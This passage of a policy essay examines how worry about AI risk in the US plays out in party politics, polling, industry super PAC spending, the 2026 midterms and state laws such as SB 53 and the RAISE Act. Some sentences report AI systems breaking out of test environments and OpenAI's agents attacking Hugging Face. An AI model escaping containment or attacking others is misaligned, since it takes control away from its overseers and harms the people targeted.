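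Some of the gap may reflect age rather than politics. Young adults lean left, and they are the group whose concern has kept rising in the Pew Research Center's polls. If young people worry about AI because they are starting their careers, liberals as a group will look more worried too. *The Politics of AI* (2026) gives an example of a misleading party gap. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to use AI often at work, by 30 to 25 per cent, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after accounting for education.

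Between 2023 and 2026 the presidency changed hands, Sanders took up the issue, data centres became unpopular and AI systems broke out of their test environments. YouGov's two figures cannot show which of these mattered, and neither can polls that question different people each time. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people for years, recording what they read and whom they trusted. So nobody can say yet that messages linking AI risk to political issues divided people by party, though there are good reasons to think some of them could.

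### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Researchers could test one of these causes directly by giving people the same warning about extinction, attributing it at random to a Democrat or a Republican, and comparing how worried the two groups become. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 cover other subjects or vary something other than the messenger's party.

Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments about an imaginary free trade agreement, varying which parties supported it. People liked the agreement less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. They also became more likely to look for further information. If people respond to AI policy the same way, Sanders's support for a ban on superintelligence will make some Republicans like the ban less, though it may lead others to find out more about it.

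Learning where a party stands on a policy may change people's views less outside an experiment. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, tested party cues as they appear in news coverage and found that most people barely changed their views on policy. Real reports usually include more information about the policy itself, which gives readers something else to judge it by. But the finding may not hold for people who hear one party's politicians repeat a warning for years, which is very different from reading a single news story.

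*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. Because the statements differed, voters may have been responding to the words rather than the speakers. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) varied the messenger, but only between a scientist and a journalist.

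In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives found the Hugging Face story more convincing than AI executives' warnings, perhaps because people can check whether an event happened and so rely less on trusting whoever describes it. Conservatives and liberals still had different doubts about regulation. Conservatives distrusted bureaucrats, while some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

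*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* describes another experiment, which ran from August to November 2026. The researchers planned to have people think about either their economic or their cultural identity, then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. This could show whether the choice of issue divides people even when no politician is involved.

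### Should campaigners try to keep both parties?

The public does not yet clearly prefer either party on AI. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have done better than Trump on various issues, the answer "about the same" was most common for AI regulation.

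Several groups are trying to keep AI risk nonpartisan. The Future of Life Institute got Steve Bannon and Susan Rice to endorse the same declaration. *Preventing AI safety politicization*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests annual briefings for politicians of both parties, joint statements by experts with different politics, and early access to research for journalists on both sides. It also advises campaigners neither to join nor to attack the movement working on problems such as biased algorithms, because the public associates that work with the left.

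The post cites American gun control as a warning of how an issue can become partisan. Until the late 1970s, officials and experts treated gun control mostly as a way to prevent crime. Then the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and the parties' positions moved apart. The post contrasts this with protecting the ozone layer, where the evidence was clear and the industry helped find a solution. AI looks less promising, since experts disagree about the risk of extinction and parts of the industry are spending heavily to defeat regulation.

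The post also advises campaigners to avoid framing the issue as socialism against capitalism. Sanders and Bannon both attack billionaires, but such attacks are hard to combine with this advice and may repel Republicans who admire business.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* takes a stricter view. It argues that campaigners cannot avoid politics when they ask for treaties or licences, but that each opinion they offer on immigration or feminism makes them less credible to people who disagree. A message that links AI risk to a political issue is a borderline case. A campaigner can use job losses to explain what AI is becoming able to do without taking a side on trade unions, but unions in the coalition may well expect support in return.

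Other advocates think the drawbacks of trying to please both parties outweigh the benefits. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that norms against partisan talk have left effective altruists with a poor understanding of the American government, which may matter more to their causes than any other institution. *The current AI strategic landscape* describes a left-right split as a serious problem that is almost inevitable. Its author would like to draw conservatives to AI safety but has "zero interest" in pretending to be one.

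Tying AI risk to one party also has advantages. A party brings activists, money and politicians who keep raising a subject after news coverage fades, and a party with a majority can pass a major law without the other's help. Campaigners may not have much choice about whether a party takes up the issue. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, accuses the pollster Blue Rose Research of looking for whatever language about AI "increases support for Democrats". If AI wins votes for Democrats, they will campaign on it whether or not campaigners on AI risk want to stay neutral.

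If only one party supports a law on AI, its opponents can undo it when they take power, as happened to much of the 2022 climate law. A treaty with China would be even harder to secure with one party's support, because ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats for decades.

How much a partisan divide matters depends partly on when dangerous AI arrives. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* expects the next presidential term to be decisive and recommends finding a candidate in either party who is sincerely worried. It argues that both parties' nominees will talk about caution by the general election, so the important choice is in the primaries. On that timetable, tying the issue to the Democrats would be a gamble on who wins in 2028. If the danger comes sooner, Trump will be the president who has to act, and a movement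 that most Republicans see as hostile to him will find it harder to get his attention.

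## Does wider worry change votes or laws?

In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters called human extinction by AI likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026) points out in *NEW POLL* that a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI among their top two issues.

Subtracting that quarter from the 27 per cent leaves about 2 per cent of voters who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. So roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 5 to 6 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

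### Why people fear AI but vote on something else

Voters can only act on a worry if the candidates differ on it. In July 2026, 51 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. People who agree with neither party have to choose between candidates on other grounds, however worried they are.

Some people may also hold the belief less firmly than their answer suggests, because calling extinction "likely" in a survey commits nobody to anything.

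Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it with abortion. Ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, was always unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. The comparison is encouraging for campaigners, but angry voters might not know which party to punish after an AI disaster. They knew with abortion because the two parties had taken opposite sides on it for decades.

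### How high does AI rank?

Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern, though only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

Every month Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From January to July 2026, less than half of one per cent named the advance of computers or technology, except in April, when 1 per cent did. Some people who worry about AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but no more than 3 per cent gave that answer in any month. In July, 28 per cent named the government or poor leadership.

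Newer figures look much higher. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35 per cent of adults told AP-NORC in October that AI was among the most important issues in their vote. But people could choose any number of issues, and 85 per cent chose the economy. After the election, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres had been a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one.

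| When | What people had to say about AI | Share who did | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 (Gallup) | Name technology, unprompted, as the country's most important problem | under 0.5% | government or poor leadership, 28% |
| May and June 2026 (Jain) | Put AI in their top two issues | 6% | |
| October 2026 (EconoTimes, on a Gallup poll) | Call data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress | 30% | the situation in Iran, 47% |
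| October 2026 (EconoTimes, on an AP-NORC poll) | Call AI one of the most important issues in their vote | 35% | the economy, 85% |
| November 2026 (CBS News) | Call data centres a major factor in their vote | over 50% | |

The figures rise down the table mainly because the questions get easier to say yes to. None of the later polls repeats an earlier question, so they can't show whether the warnings of September 2026 made AI a higher priority. In November, an Associated Press survey asked about 80,000 midterm voters a harder question, which was to name the most important issue facing the country. About four in ten named the economy and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues, including AI, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

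Politicians act on what they believe voters care about, which may differ from what voters tell pollsters, though in this case the two were close. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, asked which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6 per cent included AI or data centres, while 93 per cent included inflation and the cost of living. The share that included AI was almost the same among Democratic and Republican staff.

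### When does public opinion change policy?

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy did not change in a third of the cases. When it did, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. In 2003 Paul Burstein reviewed later research and concluded that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy, and a larger one when an issue is salient.

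Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were much more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes with what average citizens, wealthy citizens and organised interest groups had wanted. After accounting for the preferences of wealthy citizens and interest groups, they found that average citizens' preferences made almost no difference. Other political scientists replied that average and wealthy citizens usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way even if their preferences aren't the reason.

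In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), a study of company takeover rules in several European countries and Japan, Pepper Culpepper explains why salience might matter so much. When few voters are paying attention, politicians rely on companies for expertise and have little to lose by doing what they ask, but they risk losing an election if they side with the companies while many voters are watching. Most questions about regulating AI are technical, which suits companies that prefer to settle them quietly.

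Gun control shows that broad support can achieve little by itself. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on all gun buyers, yet a Senate bill to extend the checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents were fewer, but many of them voted on gun control alone. The large majority of Americans who want safety standards for AI could end up in the same position.

Studies like Page and Shapiro's can't rule out that something else moved both the public and the politicians, but two experiments can. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen legislators in support of an anti-bullying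 bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it.

No rich industry opposed either subject, so the effect on an AI bill would probably be smaller. But the Michigan result suggests that a few people who call their legislators can matter even when most voters rank an issue low. Wiblin gives similar advice about AI, and adds that politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. If so, worry could influence politicians before it affects any election.

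Trippenbach and colleagues are confident that campaigns to raise salience can change policy. They cite a count of nearly 300 interest groups credited with changing American policy since 1945, but without the number that tried and failed, the count doesn't show how often such groups succeed.

### Canvassing for Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Because he was best known for AI risk, his campaign was a rare test of whether the issue could win votes.

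One volunteer, who had canvassed for various candidates for about 160 hours since 2020, spent around five shifts that spring talking to people who stopped to look at Bores's leaflets. The volunteer was surprised that about nine in ten people stayed for the full conversation when told things like "we could lose control over it". Canvassers normally have to start from whatever the voter already cares about.

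The volunteer counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. A conversation counted as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or gave a name and postcode, and the volunteer also judged them at least 15 per cent more likely to vote for Bores.

This report is useful for showing what strangers will put up with, but it gives little evidence about votes. The volunteer who tried to persuade voters also judged whether it had worked, and claimed to be good at starting such conversations. People who stop for a political leaflet are unusual, and so is Manhattan, where many voters have degrees. A critic pointed out that voters may also have taken "lose control" to mean abuse by companies or governments. The volunteer had not asked anyone to say that extinction worried them more than unemployment, and found that people took the danger to jobs more seriously. A better test would have used an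 AI script on some randomly chosen blocks and a script about rent on others, then asked residents of both how they planned to vote.

Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won the June primary (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026), and Bores came second. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

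Leading the Future, the industry's main political network, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner also wanted safer AI, so both sides can interpret the result in their favor.

According to NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026), the city's congressional primaries that night also depended on views of Israel and the desire for younger leaders. Public worry probably helped make AI safety a sensible position for a Manhattan Democrat, but once two leading candidates had adopted it, the issue could do little to help voters choose between them.

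### What did the industry's money buy?

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on an election if it does not coordinate with the candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, which wants more regulation, has significant support from Anthropic, so the contest was partly between AI companies, and Public First did not depend on small donations from worried citizens.

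Spending like this can help an industry even if it changes no election result. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes one aim of the industry's groups as punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules. A legislator in another state who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to push such rules, and election results would not show that effect. The $15 million spent to support him sends the opposite signal, that a legislator who takes on the industry can expect help.

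The threat only works while the groups look powerful, so they have a reason to back candidates who are already likely to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise put most of its roughly $10 million of general-election spending into safe seats.

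By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the industry's groups were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. This is some of the best evidence that public hostility affected anyone's behaviour in the campaign. The hostility changed how the industry spent its money, which is a smaller effect than changing what it is allowed to build.

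Wiblin describes a less visible campaign in which automated accounts on X post many messages against regulation. He doesn't know who pays for them. If journalists and officials mistake the accounts for real people, they may conclude that the public is more divided than polls suggest. The New Mexico experiment indicates that legislators' beliefs about their voters affect how the legislators vote.

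### The November midterms

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats also took control of Congress. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping them.

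It may have helped, but Democrats had plenty of other advantages. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, Trump's approval stood at 36 per cent in an AP-NORC poll, and voters were worried about prices and a war with Iran. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 67 per cent disapproved of his record on AI. That was close to the 64 per cent who disapproved of him in general, so many of them may just have disliked Trump.

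According to Stan's report, most Republicans supported by either side of the AI fight lost in the closest races, which makes it harder to credit AI with the result. If voters had been punishing candidates for the industry's support, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done better than those the industry supported. It seems more likely that voters were punishing Republicans, whichever side supported them.

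The exit polls suggest the same. Most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, according to CBS News. But most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Opposition that is common in both parties and rarely makes anyone switch can't have changed who won many seats, although a few switchers would be enough in a very close race.

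Some accounts of the election combine AI with cryptocurrency, which makes the results seem like stronger evidence about AI than they are. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side these two industries supported had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. About $170 million of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent $64 million of it in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

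Public opinion had its clearest effect in ballot measures. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures on the same day. They could answer a direct question without abandoning their party, and worry about AI's physical presence was plainly a cause of the result. Like the European shoppers who refused genetically modified food, these voters had an easy way to act on their worry, but no ballot measure gave them a similar choice about superintelligence.

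### Did worry produce any laws?

The strongest American laws on catastrophic AI risk predate the warnings of September 2026 and were signed when hardly anyone ranked AI as a priority. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

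Specialists influenced California's AI law more than voters did. After vetoing SB 1047, the governor asked a group of academics for advice, and legislators used their report in writing the milder SB 53, which Anthropic then endorsed. Polls showing that voters supported regulation probably made the bill politically safer for him to sign. This suggests that a law can pass without a mass movement if it requires little of companies.

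Familiar issues had already helped keep such laws possible. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Governors, state attorneys general and parents' groups had campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated, saying it could let technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. Few of these people were campaigning about extinction, but the two state laws might not exist if they had lost. The campaign succeeded because organised groups made a definite demand, and it did not need ordinary voters to rank AI highly.

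The response to the September warnings was mostly talk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, as wanting to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Bernie Sanders proposed his ban on superintelligence the same month. Neither idea had become law by early December.

It is hard to say how much public concern influenced even these proposals. The heads of the companies were asking for a slowdown themselves, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before. A senator could have reacted to either, regardless of public opinion. Sanders had also been warning about loss of control well before September, so public alarm may only have given him a larger audience.

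The Democrats elected in November do not take control of Congress until January 2027, and Trump, who opposes an AI slowdown, remains president until January 2029. If he vetoes an AI bill, its supporters will need two-thirds of both houses to override him, which will require many Republican votes. Those Republicans have just seen their voters support them despite opposing data centres.
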